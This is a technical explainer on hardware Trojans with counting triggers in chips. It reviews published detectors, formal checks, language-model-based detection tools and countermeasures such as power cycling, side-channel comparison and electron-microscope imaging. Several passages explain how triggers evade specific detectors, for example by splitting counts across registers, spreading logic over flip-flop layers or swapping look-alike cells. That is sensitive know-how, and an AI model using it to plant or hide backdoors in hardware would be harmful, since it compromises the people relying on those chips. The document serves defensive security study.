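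The firing times of Imeson's prototype matched the statistical predictions, but the experiment didn't test whether the count survives a power cut. The prototype ran on an FPGA with an average delay of 24 hours, 15 times with a standard deviation of 2.84 minutes and 15 times with one of 16 minutes. It used less logic than an equivalent two-counter timer. The FPGA had no built-in flash memory, so Imeson stored the total in ordinary memory. There is little reason to doubt that the count would survive in flash, which is designed to keep data without power, but an attacker still needs a chip that contains flash or a factory that will add it.

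### The A2 Trojan: counting with a capacitor

A circuit can also keep track of events without a digital register. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) does this with capacitors, which store electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a small capacitor passes some charge to a larger one. When the voltage on the larger capacitor exceeds a threshold, the payload starts. The charge leaks away continuously, so the larger capacitor soon empties if the wire stops switching.

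If the small capacitor has capacitance C₁ and the large one C₂, each event closes a fraction C₁/(C₁ + C₂) of the gap between the present voltage and the supply voltage. In an invented example, each event closes a tenth of the gap and the trigger fires at half the supply voltage.

- If 5% of the charge leaks away between events, the voltage passes the threshold on the ninth event.
- If half of the charge leaks away between events, the voltage levels off at about 18% of the supply and never reaches the threshold, even after a trillion events.

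The circuit responds to how fast the wire switches. Yang and colleagues found that the trigger stayed on for about 1 microsecond after the switching stopped in one version and 5 microseconds in another. If the wire switched only once every millisecond, the gaps would be hundreds of times longer than that, and it would switch more than 300 billion times in ten years without setting off the trigger.

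Because of this, someone has to produce the burst, so for the attacker A2 is more like an input trigger than a lifetime counter. Yang and colleagues connected the trigger to a wire that signals division by zero, which ordinary programs rarely attempt, and wrote a program that divides by zero hundreds of times in a row. The payload changed the bit that determines whether a program has full control of the processor. That bit keeps its new value after the capacitor has emptied, so a short burst is enough.

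The researchers had a processor containing A2 manufactured, which makes the attack much better tested than most hardware Trojans in the literature. It worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and so did a second version that needs bursts on two different wires. Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, set off neither version. Five programs are a small sample, but the result isn't surprising given the sensible choice of wire.

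The capacitor version's main advantage for an attacker is its small size. Yang and colleagues also designed a digital counter for comparison, which needed 91 cells (the standard building blocks of a layout) and 382 square micrometres. The capacitor version needs as little as one cell. They describe the difference as almost two orders of magnitude, which is right for the number of cells. The difference in area is smaller, since their labelled picture of the chip shows a trigger of 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about a thirtieth of the digital version's area. A dishonest foundry could fit a trigger that small into the gaps in a finished layout without moving anything. The design text would then contain no trace of it, and Trippel and colleagues say that their definition and their detector do not cover this kind of trigger.

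A digital counter fires at the same count in every working copy, but a capacitor's behaviour depends on its surroundings. At room temperature, the version with the shorter memory fired after an average of 7.4 switches when the wire switched 120 million times a second. At 10.9 million a second, the average rose to 11.6, and two of the ten chips did not fire at all. Leakage increases exponentially with temperature, so an attacker needs faster and longer bursts to trigger a hot chip. Yang and colleagues found that varying the supply voltage between 0.8 and 1.2 volts had a weaker effect. They note that an attacker could tune the trigger so that a slow stream of events sets it off only in the cold. A tester who tried the right events in a warm laboratory would then fail to set it off.

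Other capacitor circuits also lose their charge quickly. Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris (2019), in *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design*, simulated the A2 arrangement and five alternatives, including two that an earlier study had dismissed as harmless. The minimum switching rate needed to trigger them ranged from about 18 to 86 million times a second, and each stayed on for less than 0.15 microseconds after the switching stopped. The trigger in *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of Trojans in sensors, takes much longer to charge, about four seconds. It measures how long a condition lasts, and a latch then stores the result as a single bit, but the circuit does not add up use over a device's lifetime. Flash memory can do that because its insulation holds stored charge for years.

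## How can engineers find a counting trigger in a chip design?

A counting trigger is part of the design from the start, even if it takes years to fire, so engineers can look for its parts in the design text or in the list of logic gates that software makes from it. General detectors look for logic that seems to do nothing, which is how most Trojans look before they fire. Bomberman, a more specialised tool, checks how register values change over time. It is probably the best published method for finding counting triggers, but it covers only those that fit its definition, and a person still has to judge whatever it flags.

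### Four general detectors

Designers routinely measure code coverage, the share of lines in the design text that their tests execute. Checking only the lines that no test executes can miss a Trojan, as Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) show in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*. In their example, two control bits decide whether a circuit outputs a good value or an attacker's value. Tests with the bits set to 00, 01 and 10 execute every line, and the output is good each time. The circuit outputs the attacker's value only when the bits are set to 11.

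Their own method, unused circuit identification (UCI), compares signals instead of lines of code. Software lists all pairs of signals in which data flows from one to the other. It then runs the designers' tests and crosses off every pair whose signals ever differ. If two signals stay equal throughout the tests, the logic between them had no effect, so a wire could replace it. In the example, the only pair left is the good value and the output, and the logic between them contains the attack.

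UCI looks for two signals that stay equal during tests. It can flag a simple counting trigger long before it fires, because the payload leaves the normal signal unchanged until then. But a year after UCI appeared, Sturton, Hicks and others showed how to build Trojans without such a pair. Trippel and colleagues point out that splitting the count between two registers can also avoid creating one, if each half reaches its own target during the tests but the two never do so together.

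FANCI needs no tests because it analyzes the circuit's logic directly. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues explain in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* that it looks for inputs that almost never affect the output. For each input, it estimates a control value, which is the fraction of rows in the circuit's truth table (the list of outputs for every combination of inputs) where changing that input changes the output. Take a three-bit comparator that outputs 1 only for 101. Changing its first bit changes the output only when the other two bits are 01, which is true in two of the eight rows, so the control value is 0.25. In a comparator for a 40-bit count, changing a bit still matters in only two rows, but the table has more than a trillion. Checking them all would take too long, so FANCI samples the rows.

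*VeriTrust*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, looks for inputs that the circuit could do without. Suppose a circuit has two data inputs, and an attacker adds two more that make it give wrong answers when both are 1. This never happens during the tests, so they cover at most 12 of the 16 rows in the truth table. VeriTrust can fill in the untested rows with any values, including ones that make the output depend only on the data inputs. The attacker's two inputs are then unnecessary, so VeriTrust flags them. If the tests are incomplete, some harmless inputs will look unnecessary too.

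Zhang and colleagues said that VeriTrust was guaranteed to find any Trojan that leaves the circuit's normal function intact, including one with a counter. But in 2014 three of them published DeTrust, a way of building Trojans that gets past both VeriTrust and FANCI. Both tools mostly examine the logic between one layer of flip-flops and the next, so an attacker can make each stretch of logic look ordinary by spreading the trigger over several layers.

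The fourth detector looks for the counter itself. In a binary counter that goes up by one, a bit flips only when all the bits below it are 1, much as an odometer wheel turns when the wheels to its right all show 9. *WordRev* searches the list of gates for flip-flops wired this way, so it doesn't need the design text or any tests. It misses counters that advance in uneven steps or spread their count over several registers.

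Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, used related methods to work out the function of 45% to 93% of the gates in eight test designs. They stress that their software helps an analyst and does not detect Trojans by itself. It can find a counter in a design, but the analyst has to decide whether the counter belongs there.

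| Detector | What it flags | Needs test runs? | Variants it catches, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | Logic that has no effect during tests | Yes | 4 |
| FANCI | Inputs that almost never affect the output | No | 0 |
| VeriTrust | Inputs that seem unnecessary after the tests | Yes | 0 |
| WordRev | Flip-flops with the wiring of a counter | No | 2 |

The last column comes from an analysis by Trippel and colleagues of the six variants of counting trigger. The zeros slightly understate how well the tools work. FANCI catches a plain 40-bit counter, the example Waksman and colleagues use to explain the tool, but it scores zero because an attacker who knows about FANCI can disguise the comparator in any of the variants. The tools would do better against a careless attacker, but a careful one could evade all four at once, since Trippel and colleagues designed a single trigger to do so.

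### The FANCI red-team exercise

Most developers of Trojan detectors have tested them only on Trojans they chose themselves. FANCI is an exception, because at the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, research groups from several continents built circuits with hidden backdoors and tried to get them past it. The groups could use any circuit, so some designs were new to FANCI's developers. A team earned one point for an undetected backdoor that was active much of the time, and up to five for one that could also escape high-quality testing. The developers had about three days for all the entries and spent about an hour per design reviewing the results by hand.

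FANCI detected all the stealthy backdoors but only a few of the frequently active ones. The three teams that the judges rated best built seven backdoors in total, including two that the developers examined after the contest.

- FANCI caught four, one of which waited for a particular 66-bit value. Two of the four took considerable manual work to track down.
- It missed two that were active too often to look unusual. One responded to the reset signal, and the other worked during the negative edge of the clock.
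- It did not easily detect the seventh, which fired often and had a flip-flop between almost every pair of complex gates. Waksman and colleagues say that anybody who looked at the list of gates would immediately see that something was wrong, but finding the payload could be quite hard.

The frequently active backdoors are less worrying, because ordinary tests have a good chance of setting them off. The seventh is more worrying because it used extra layers of flip-flops, a weakness that FANCI's developers already knew about and that DeTrust later exploited. The contest is also weak evidence about counting triggers, because none of the descriptions of these seven backdoors mentions a count of clock cycles or uses.

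FANCI was also too slow to finish some modules in the three days available, so the developers had to accept incomplete runs.

### Formal checks with a cycle limit

Engineers can also use bounded model checking, in which software checks every possible sequence of inputs up to a fixed number of clock cycles. This is much more thorough than running tests, but it can miss a trigger whose count runs past that limit. In *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018), a commercial tool easily finds a Trojan that waits for a specific sequence of patterns, and shows what triggers it. The researchers then add a 20-bit counter that starts after the sequence and delays the payload by 2^20 cycles, or just over a million, so a check that covers fewer cycles will not reach the payload.

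They also design the trigger's registers to ignore the reset signal so that, unlike the simple counters described earlier, the trigger would keep its progress when the circuit is reset between tests.

### How Bomberman clears registers

Bomberman looks for a counting trigger without having to reach the trigger value. It relies on two properties from Trippel and colleagues' definition: while the trigger is dormant, its register never repeats a value and never takes every possible value. The procedure has five steps.

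1. The software reads the design and builds a graph of its signals, with a link wherever one signal feeds another.
2. It lists every register. It also traces each intermediate signal back to the registers that feed it and lists those registers as a group, because a count could be spread over them.
3. It marks every register and every group as suspicious.
4. It goes through the values recorded during the designers' simulations. It clears any register or group that returns to an earlier value, or that has held every value it can store.
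5. It reports the rest to engineers, who read the connected logic or write more tests.

The graph in the first step keeps the number of groups manageable, because most registers in a circuit aren't connected in a way that would let them work as one counter. The order of the registers in a group doesn't matter, because it doesn't affect whether a combination of values repeats.

Here is an invented example with three 3-bit registers, each able to hold a number from 0 to 7. Register A holds data. Register B tracks a position in a list of eight items. Register C belongs to a counting trigger that adds one at every second step and fires when the register reaches 5.

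| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 (cleared) | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 (cleared) | 3 |

Bomberman clears A at step 4, when it returns to 6, and B at step 8, when it has held all eight values. C is still suspicious because it has held four values so far and repeated none. Staying at the same value for two steps does not count as a repeat, because the register has to leave the value and come back. If the simulation continues, C reaches 5 at step 11 and the payload starts, which the tests should catch. If the simulation stops before then, C remains on the list of suspects.

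Now suppose B and C feed the same comparator. Bomberman also tracks them together, as if they were one 6-bit register. At step 9, B returns to 0, but C has reached 4. This combination is new, so the pair remains suspicious, and hiding part of the count in a register that repeats doesn't help the attacker.

### Why repeating a test helps

Engineers can quickly rule out small registers. A one-bit register has held both its values as soon as it switches on or off. Large registers are harder to rule out, because a 128-bit register could never run through all its values, and random test data will practically never give it the same value twice.

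Trippel and colleagues had this problem with an encryption circuit. After 75 encryptions with random keys and data, Bomberman still had not cleared many harmless registers. They then repeated the same 75 encryptions without resetting the circuit. Ordinary data registers returned to their earlier values because their contents depend on the inputs, so Bomberman could clear them, but a counting trigger's register kept moving to new values because its contents depend on how much has happened since the last reset. After about 1,200 clock cycles, only the planted triggers were still suspicious.

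A reset between the two runs would spoil the comparison, because the trigger's register would also restart and repeat its old values. This is another reason for testers to include some long runs without a reset.

Tests for processors need more careful planning, because they have to send the processor down the same path twice as well as give it the same data. Bomberman's output helps by showing which registers the tests have barely used. On one processor, the tests supplied with the design left several configuration registers unused, so the researchers wrote an extra program to use them.

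### Results on four designs

Trippel and colleagues planted all six variants in each of four open-source designs, and Bomberman flagged all 24. The simulations lasted less than a million clock cycles.

| Design | Items flagged at the end | Planted triggers | Harmless items | Bomberman's run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption circuit | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 seconds |
| UART, which handles serial communication | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 seconds |
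| RISC-V processor | 19 | 6 | 13 | 11 seconds |
| OR1200 processor | 9 | 6 | 3 | 23 seconds |

The researchers planted these triggers themselves, following their own definition, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The number of harmless items flagged is more informative because it could easily have been much worse. The researchers also ran 25 random test sequences on clean versions of the encryption circuit and the UART, repeating each sequence once, and Bomberman flagged nothing at the end of any of them.

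The reported false positive rate is below 1.2%. This must be a share of everything Bomberman checked, because 13 of the 19 items on the RISC-V list, or 68%, were harmless. An engineer can go through 19 items by hand, but a commercial chip with dozens of design blocks would probably produce a much longer list.

Ten of the 13 harmless RISC-V items never changed during the tests. They came from unused features, a register that always holds zero, and similar sources. Bomberman can't clear a register that holds a single value, because the register never returns to an earlier value or takes on its other possible values. More tests could clear some of these items, but not the register that always holds zero.

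The other three were ordinary timeout and performance counters. Better tests won't help much with those because they really do count, so an engineer has to check what the total affects. A performance counter normally only reports its total to software, so a connection to anything else would be suspicious. A timeout counter is harder to judge because it is supposed to make something happen when it reaches a limit.

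Bomberman is also fast. As a stress test, the researchers used it to check an Arm Cortex-M0 processor design in a form that is deliberately hard to analyse, and it took just under 11 minutes on a laptop. By their figures, the four general detectors take hours or tens of hours on average.

### Can Bomberman miss a trigger?

Trippel and colleagues say that Bomberman cannot produce false negatives (triggers it fails to flag). They reason that Bomberman initially treats every register as suspicious and clears one only if its values break the definition. A trigger that fits the definition can't break it before firing, so Bomberman never clears a dormant one.

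This is correct, but it leaves out triggers that do not fit the definition. Trippel and colleagues mention two kinds. One stores its progress in an analog component, like the capacitor in the A2 Trojan, so the design text contains no register for Bomberman to list. The other resets its own count when it detects a particular behaviour in the circuit. The register then returns to an earlier value, so Bomberman rules it out as a trigger.

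Trippel and colleagues reply that a trigger of the second kind depends on data rather than a count, so engineers should look for it with a general detector such as UCI or FANCI. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but the general detectors have the gaps described above. The distinction also matters little to a buyer whose train has stopped working because of an idle-day lock like the one reported in Newag's software.

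Another gap comes from Trippel and colleagues' assumption that tests will catch any payload that starts during a simulation. Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2016), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design*, show that this assumption can fail. They describe a circuit that adds two bits, with a Trojan that fires when the bits are equal and outputs the second bit instead of the correct sum digit. If both bits are 1, the output is 1 instead of 0, and a test will catch the error. If both are 0, the output is 0, which is correct, so the test has no evidence that the Trojan fired.

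A counting trigger could escape detection in the same way if its register reached the trigger value during a test in which the payload made no difference. If the register then ran through its remaining values, Bomberman would classify it as harmless. This is mostly a concern for small registers, because a simulation of a million cycles won't take a 32-bit counter through all its values.

### Language models that read chip designs

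Since 2025, several groups have used language models to look for Trojans in design text. *TrojanLoC* (2025) detects Trojans and identifies the lines that contain them. In a common approach, a language model converts each piece of code into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and engineers train a small classifier on lists from clean and infected designs. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports an F1 score of 99% for one method of this kind at identifying infected modules. The F1 score combines the share of Trojans a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

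A score this high is less useful than it seems, because Trojans are rare. Suppose a detector finds 99% of infected modules and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one module in 1,000 is infected, the detector will raise about ten false alarms for each Trojan it finds. The score also depends on whether real Trojans resemble the ones in the test set. Haider and colleagues criticised older detectors on these grounds. VeriTrust and FANCI could find all the Trojans in Trust-Hub, a widely used public collection. But most of those Trojans switched on their payload through a single wire, which made them among the simplest to detect.

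A language model can also run other tools. In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about chip security and checks uploaded design files. They hid a Trojan in a small block used in AES encryption and tested the assistant on it. After receiving three particular bytes in a row, the Trojan leaks the secret key through a status light over eight clock cycles. The assistant worked in four stages.

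1. A syntax check found no errors.
2. A count of the flip-flops found seven that the block did not need.
3. The language model wrote a test that sent the three bytes, and a simulation showed the key leaking.
4. A bounded model checker confirmed that the light could switch on when it should have stayed off. This took three attempts, because the language model's first two sets of properties were too broad.

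This example shows well how the tools work together, but it is weak evidence that VeriChat can find an unknown Trojan. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the team that ran the test also designed and planted the Trojan. They gave its registers names such as "trojan_armed", which a real attacker would be unlikely to do. The test in the third stage contained the exact trigger sequence, so the language model must already have found it in the code. Seven extra flip-flops are also much easier to notice in a tiny block than in a processor with thousands.

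The demonstration used a Trojan with an input trigger, so it does not show how VeriChat would handle a counting trigger. Reading the code could work for a counting trigger too, since the target number has to appear in the design in some form. An engineer could then simulate the design with the suspicious register set just below that number and run a few more steps. But like other bounded checks, the fourth stage might stop before a long count reached its target.

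Saha and colleagues also report that 87.73% of VeriChat's factual claims were correct, more than 23 percentage points above the next-best system. The figure comes from VeriChat's answers to 40 questions about hardware security, so it does not measure how many Trojans the tool finds. About one claim in eight was wrong, so an engineer would have to check every claim.

Independent tests would be more informative than further demonstrations. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) is a step towards them. It uses a contest's chip-design procedures and cell libraries to evaluate LoRD, a method for locating Trojans in a list of gates without a trusted chip for comparison. It leaves tests on a wider range of industrial designs to future work.

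*AttackonCTF* (2026), a study of how to protect hardware hacking competitions from contestants who use language models, uses a method that would suit counting triggers well. It gives GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 26 hardware modules with 50 known vulnerabilities, then measures the share of vulnerabilities they find and the share of their reports that are correct. It repeats each test three times. It also disguises the code to four degrees, which should show whether a model relies on helpful names. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for counting triggers, in which one group plants them and another, with no knowledge of the design, has to find them.

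## How can a finished chip be checked or kept from reaching its trigger?

Checks on a design can't find a Trojan that a foundry adds afterwards, and they also miss some triggers in the design itself. Engineers who can't rule out a hidden counter can still stop many counters from reaching their targets by cutting the power often enough. This erases a count held in ordinary registers, but not one that the trigger has saved in flash memory. The strongest check for tampering by a foundry is to photograph a sample chip under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design files, though the imaging process destroys the sample.

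### Cutting the power in time

In 2011 Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University proposed three ways to keep triggers from firing in a chip whose parts nobody fully trusts. The one aimed at counters cuts the power to each unit of the chip at regular intervals. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) explains how to choose the interval. Before manufacture, testers run the unit from a fresh start for some number of clock cycles, called the validated period, and see no misbehaviour. If the power always goes off before the unit has run that long, a counter of clock cycles can only reach values it already reached harmlessly in testing.

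If the tests last 10 million cycles, which is Waksman's figure for a typical test, and the finished chip runs at 1 GHz, the validated period is a hundredth of a second. If the chip cuts the unit's power every 9 milliseconds, no cycle counter in the unit gets past 9 million, so a 40-bit counter that needs 18 minutes to run down will never fire. If each interruption takes 9 microseconds (an invented figure), the unit is off for 0.1% of the time.

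The interval has to be this short because simulation is slow. At 10,000 simulated cycles per second, 10 million cycles take about 17 minutes. To justify cutting power only once a day, testers would have to simulate 86 trillion cycles, which would take more than 270 years. They could instead run a manufactured sample at full speed for a day, but they would need a way to check all of its output.

Cutting the power is safer than sending a reset signal, since an attacker can build registers that the signal doesn't clear. But it also erases any information the unit needs to keep. Many units keep none, because they only apply a function to their inputs. For the others, the chip has to copy the necessary data elsewhere and restore it afterwards, and an attacker might hide the count in that data. Waksman replies that the hidden count would make the unit's output wrong during testing, and that one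 honest test engineer would be enough to notice. This is convincing if every saved bit has only one correct value, but less so if the format has spare bits that nobody checks.

The guarantee also depends on what the trigger counts. If it counts interrupts, 10 million quiet cycles in the laboratory may include 100 of them, while 10 million cycles in a busy server may include 1,000. A trigger set to fire after 500 interrupts would then pass the tests but fire in the server before the next power cut. Testers therefore have to make the events that a trigger might count at least as frequent during testing as they will be in use.

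### Scrambling and reordering the inputs

The other two measures guard against input triggers. One encrypts data before it enters an untrusted unit, so the attacker's chosen pattern never arrives in its original form. This is easy for a unit that only stores or moves data, because the chip can combine each value with a changing random number on the way in and remove the number on the way out.

For a unit that calculates, the scrambling has to suit the calculation so that the chip can recover the correct answer. Suppose a unit squares numbers and an attacker has made 7 the trigger. To square 7, the chip multiplies it by a random number, say 3, and sends the unit 21. The unit returns 441, and the chip divides this by 3² to get the correct answer, 49, without the unit ever receiving a 7. Scrambling could turn a harmless value into the trigger, but for a 64-bit pattern the chance is about one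 in 18 billion billion.

A malicious unit could try to work out the random numbers and undo the scrambling. The Columbia researchers built a circuit to do this for an encryption unit, but the circuit made the design about 22 times larger, which anyone reviewing the chip would notice.

The last measure is to change the order of events. A memory controller might have a backdoor that responds to 50 reads and writes in a particular sequence. Fifty different operations can be ordered in about 3 × 10^64 ways, so even a modest shuffle makes the triggering sequence very unlikely. If reordering would change the result, the chip can insert dummy operations instead to break up the sequence.

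Neither measure helps much against a trigger that only counts events, because the count doesn't depend on their content or order. Dummy operations could even make the count rise faster. The measures do help against mixed triggers, such as a pattern that works only after the ten-thousandth use.

The measures appear to add little overhead. In the 2011 evaluation, they slowed a standard set of programs by less than 1% on average. Waksman later applied them to a complete microcontroller, the TµC1. They covered every module except the adder, which got a second copy for comparison, and the protected chip was less than 8% larger. However, a microcontroller is a fairly easy case because it has few units and simple connections.

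### Timers that survive a power cut

Imeson and colleagues say that existing countermeasures cannot practically detect or disable their random timer, which keeps its total in non-volatile memory. They are right about power cuts. Each attempt in the one-year version takes about 28 microseconds, so more than 300 fit between power cuts 9 milliseconds apart. Cutting the power every 20 microseconds would stop this version, but the attacker could then shorten the attempts.

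Waksman had considered non-volatile memory two years earlier and thought it somewhat impractical for attackers. It requires a different manufacturing process, so adding it to an ordinary chip would raise suspicion at several stages. The exceptions are units that already need such memory, such as the security chips that store a computer's keys. This argument works well for a processor made without flash, but it is weaker for microcontrollers, which often have flash on the same chip to hold their programs.

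So power cuts still protect any block that cannot write to lasting memory. A designer who buys blocks from other companies can keep them disconnected from the flash memory, or let them reach it only through a trusted unit that checks what they write. Checking how the blocks are wired is much easier than searching them for an unknown counter.

A random timer that fires on a single match needs no memory, so power cuts don't affect it either. But its firing time is too unpredictable for an attacker who wants a delay.

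### Comparing power use and delay

The Columbia measures also assume an honest foundry. A dishonest one could add a counter or disconnect the circuit that cuts the power. Buyers can look for such changes by measuring side channels, which are physical by-products of a chip's work, such as its power use or the time signals take to cross it. They measure a few chips, take those chips apart to confirm that they match the design, and use the measurements as a reference for the rest.

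A counting trigger should in principle be detectable before it fires, because it has to keep switching to count, and each switch draws a little current. In a binary counter, the last bit changes at every step, the next at every second step, the next at every fourth, and so on, which comes to just under two changes per step on average. By contrast, a trigger that waits for a particular input pattern may hardly switch at all until something like that pattern arrives.

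Two changes per step is a very weak signal. If 100,000 flip-flops change in a typical clock cycle, the hidden counter adds 0.002% to that activity. Transistors never come out exactly alike, so two untampered chips of the same design might differ in power use by 2%, a thousand times as much. Repeating the measurement averages out random noise in the instruments, but not this difference, which stays the same every time. Hou, He and colleagues (2018) note in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* that the problem gets worse in newer generations of chips, which have more transistors and vary more.

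Testers can more easily detect a hidden counter of clock cycles if they hold the chip's inputs constant and measure one region at a time, because the counter keeps switching while most of the circuitry around it stops. A counter of uses stops too, so testers would have to use the chip while measuring it and compare the activity with what the design predicts.

Delay measurements can reveal the payload's connection to the rest of the chip, because an extra gate on a working wire makes signals arrive slightly later. Here too, the added delay can be detected only if it is larger than the normal differences between chips.

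Jin and Sullivan write in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits* that side-channel comparison combined with statistics is the most effective way to find Trojans in manufactured chips. They then defeat this method with a Trojan that hides while dormant by using power gating, the technique chips use to switch off idle sections. A counting trigger can't hide completely this way, because its counter needs power to count. But an attacker could switch off the payload and leave only the small counter running.

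Side channels can also confirm that a defence is still there. Waksman proposes adding a "beacon", a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a secret key and then produces a recognisable pattern of power use. The designers entangle it with the protective circuits and don't give the foundry the key. If the finished chip produces the pattern when given the key, the foundry probably hasn't removed the protection. Waksman calls the beacon essentially a benign backdoor, and it has the same structure as one, with the key as its input trigger.

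### Comparing the chip with its design files

A more direct check is to look at the silicon. Technicians grind a chip down from the back, photograph it with a scanning electron microscope, and stitch thousands of images together. Software then checks whether each cell looks like the one the design file puts in that position.

The best public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner and colleagues. One group introduced 40 small discrepancies, as stand-ins for Trojans, across four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations. The other group found 37 of them, and the three it missed were all on the 28 nm chip. It also flagged about 500 harmless cells out of more than 1.5 million (0.03%), which a few people could review by hand.

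It was unclear whether the misses came from poor images or from the cells themselves. To find out, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They focused on vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the noise and left a clean pattern. They then compared the patterns of every two types that had the same width but different functions, scoring each pair from 0 (no dots match) to 1 (all dots match).

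| Chip generation | Average similarity | Pairs of cell types with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 |

The cells on the 28 nm chip are themselves more alike, so better microscopes would not solve the whole problem. Most of the look-alikes are pairs with opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. Dorschel and colleagues expect all newer generations to be worse, but it is too early to say because the sample includes only one 28 nm library.

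Their method found all the planted changes, including the three that the original team had missed. It produced fewer false positives on three of the chips but many more on the 65 nm chip, where bright specks in the images looked like vias. However, the 2023 changes were not chosen to be as hard to see as possible, whereas a careful attacker would swap cells for others that look like them. To show what such swaps could do, Dorschel and colleagues took the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor, and made every program run with full privileges by swapping two cells in a 28 nm version and three in a 65 nm version. They didn't manufacture these chips, but they had images of nearly all the cells involved and could tell from them that the swaps would not be visible.

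That backdoor is always on, so a program that tried to use a forbidden resource would expose it. To add a counting trigger, a foundry would have to change much more of the chip. A 20-bit counter needs 20 flip-flops, plus logic to advance the count and compare it with a set value, all in places where the design file has something else or only filler. Imaging should be good at finding an addition of that size. It might also reveal the single-cell trigger of the A2 Trojan, if the software checks the filler as carefully as the working cells.

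Designers can avoid using the look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five 28 nm pairs, the chip's area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The foundry could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble anything that belongs in the layout.

Imaging has two limits that better software can't remove. It compares the chip with the design file, so a counter that a block supplier put in the design will match. It also destroys the chip, so buyers can only check a sample. One chip can represent the whole run if the foundry altered the masks, the stencils it uses to make every chip in that run. But if someone slipped tampered chips into 1% of a shipment, inspecting ten random chips would have less than a 10% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require inspecting about 300.

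### Monitors inside a working chip

If a trigger gets through all these checks, the chip may still be able to detect the payload. In *Tamper Evident Microprocessors*, Waksman and Sethumadhavan propose building small attack detectors into the processor. Their simplest system, TrustNet, relies on most units sitting between two others. For example, the unit that decodes instructions sits between the one that fetches them and the one that carries them out. Those two units can report how many instructions went into the decoder and how many came out. If the numbers differ, the decoder has added or dropped something, and an alarm goes off.

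TrustNet only counts events, so it would miss a decoder that replaced one instruction with another. A larger version, DataWatch, also checks whether the events are of the right type. Waksman used the published design of the OpenSPARC T2, a server processor from Sun Microsystems, to work out which of its units the two systems could cover fully or partly.

These monitors work equally well whether the trigger is a count, a date or an input pattern, because they check only the result. Their basic form relies on at most one unit, or one design team, being malicious. If one person designed both the decoder and a unit that reports on it, the reports could show the same false number. The monitor that compares the reports is less of a worry, because it has only a few gates and engineers can check it completely.

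After an alarm, the owner still has a chip that has started to misbehave. Shutting it down protects secrets, but it also helps an attacker whose only goal was to stop the chip. A system that has to keep running needs a replacement chip from another manufacturer.

### Running two suppliers' chips in parallel

The owner can also run that replacement alongside the original from the start. Two components with the same function but from separate suppliers receive the same inputs, and a comparator raises an alarm when their outputs differ. Waksman compares seven defences and rates this one as requiring the least trust, since neither designer has to be honest. It roughly doubles the area and power, and adds the cost of a second design. Two components can reveal an error but not which one made it, while adding a third lets the majority overrule the one that differs.

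The suppliers' designs have to be independent. Two companies may buy the same design block from a third, and any trigger inside it will then fire in both products. Two copies of one product are worse, because they count the same events and reach the trigger together, just as solid-state drives of the same age failed together.

Owners who can get only one product can put one copy into service a month early, or give it twice the work, so that its use count stays ahead of the others. When that copy fails, they have some warning before the rest do. This requires one extra device rather than a second design, and it would also work for accidental overflows. It would not help against triggers based on a date or an input pattern, and the owner has to recognise that the failure isn't ordinary wear.

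### Defences against capacitor-based triggers

Triggers like A2, which store charge from a rapidly switching wire, need separate defences. They charge up within microseconds, so cutting the power every few milliseconds is too slow to stop them. Hou and colleagues also argue that these triggers contain too few gates to noticeably affect a chip's heat or power use.

The proposed defense, R2D2, detects the burst of switching with a small digital circuit. The circuit counts how often a guarded wire switches within a short window and interrupts the processor if the count reaches a threshold. The threshold must be above the wire's normal rate, but low enough that a burst split between two windows still reaches it in one of them. A false alarm does little harm, because the processor can check whether anything important has changed and carry on.

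Hou and colleagues tested this on a real chip, a 130 nm processor that contained both an A2-style Trojan and the monitor. In simulation, the Trojan needed about 180 switches to fire, and the alarm went off at 64 switches within 256 clock cycles. The manufactured chip also raised the alarm. The monitor took up less than 0.004% of the chip. But the researchers had connected it to the same wire as the Trojan, and a real defender wouldn't know which wire that was. They suggest connecting the monitor to many quiet wires and choosing among them after manufacture, so that the foundry can't pick an unmonitored one, but their chip did not include this feature. Bidmeshki and colleagues add that an attacker could spread the switching over several wires to stay below the threshold on each.

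Guo, Zhu and colleagues, in *When Capacitors Attack*, search the circuit instead of watching it run. Their software looks through a list of the chip's transistors and capacitors for a capacitor that switches could charge step by step, then checks whether a program could control those switches. On a small microcontroller, it found every planted trigger in 5.8 seconds with no false positives, but this result depends on their model of what such a trigger looks like. Bidmeshki and colleagues simulated six arrangements and concluded that the method would detect only the original one, because the others use smaller capacitors or a layout that the model leaves out.

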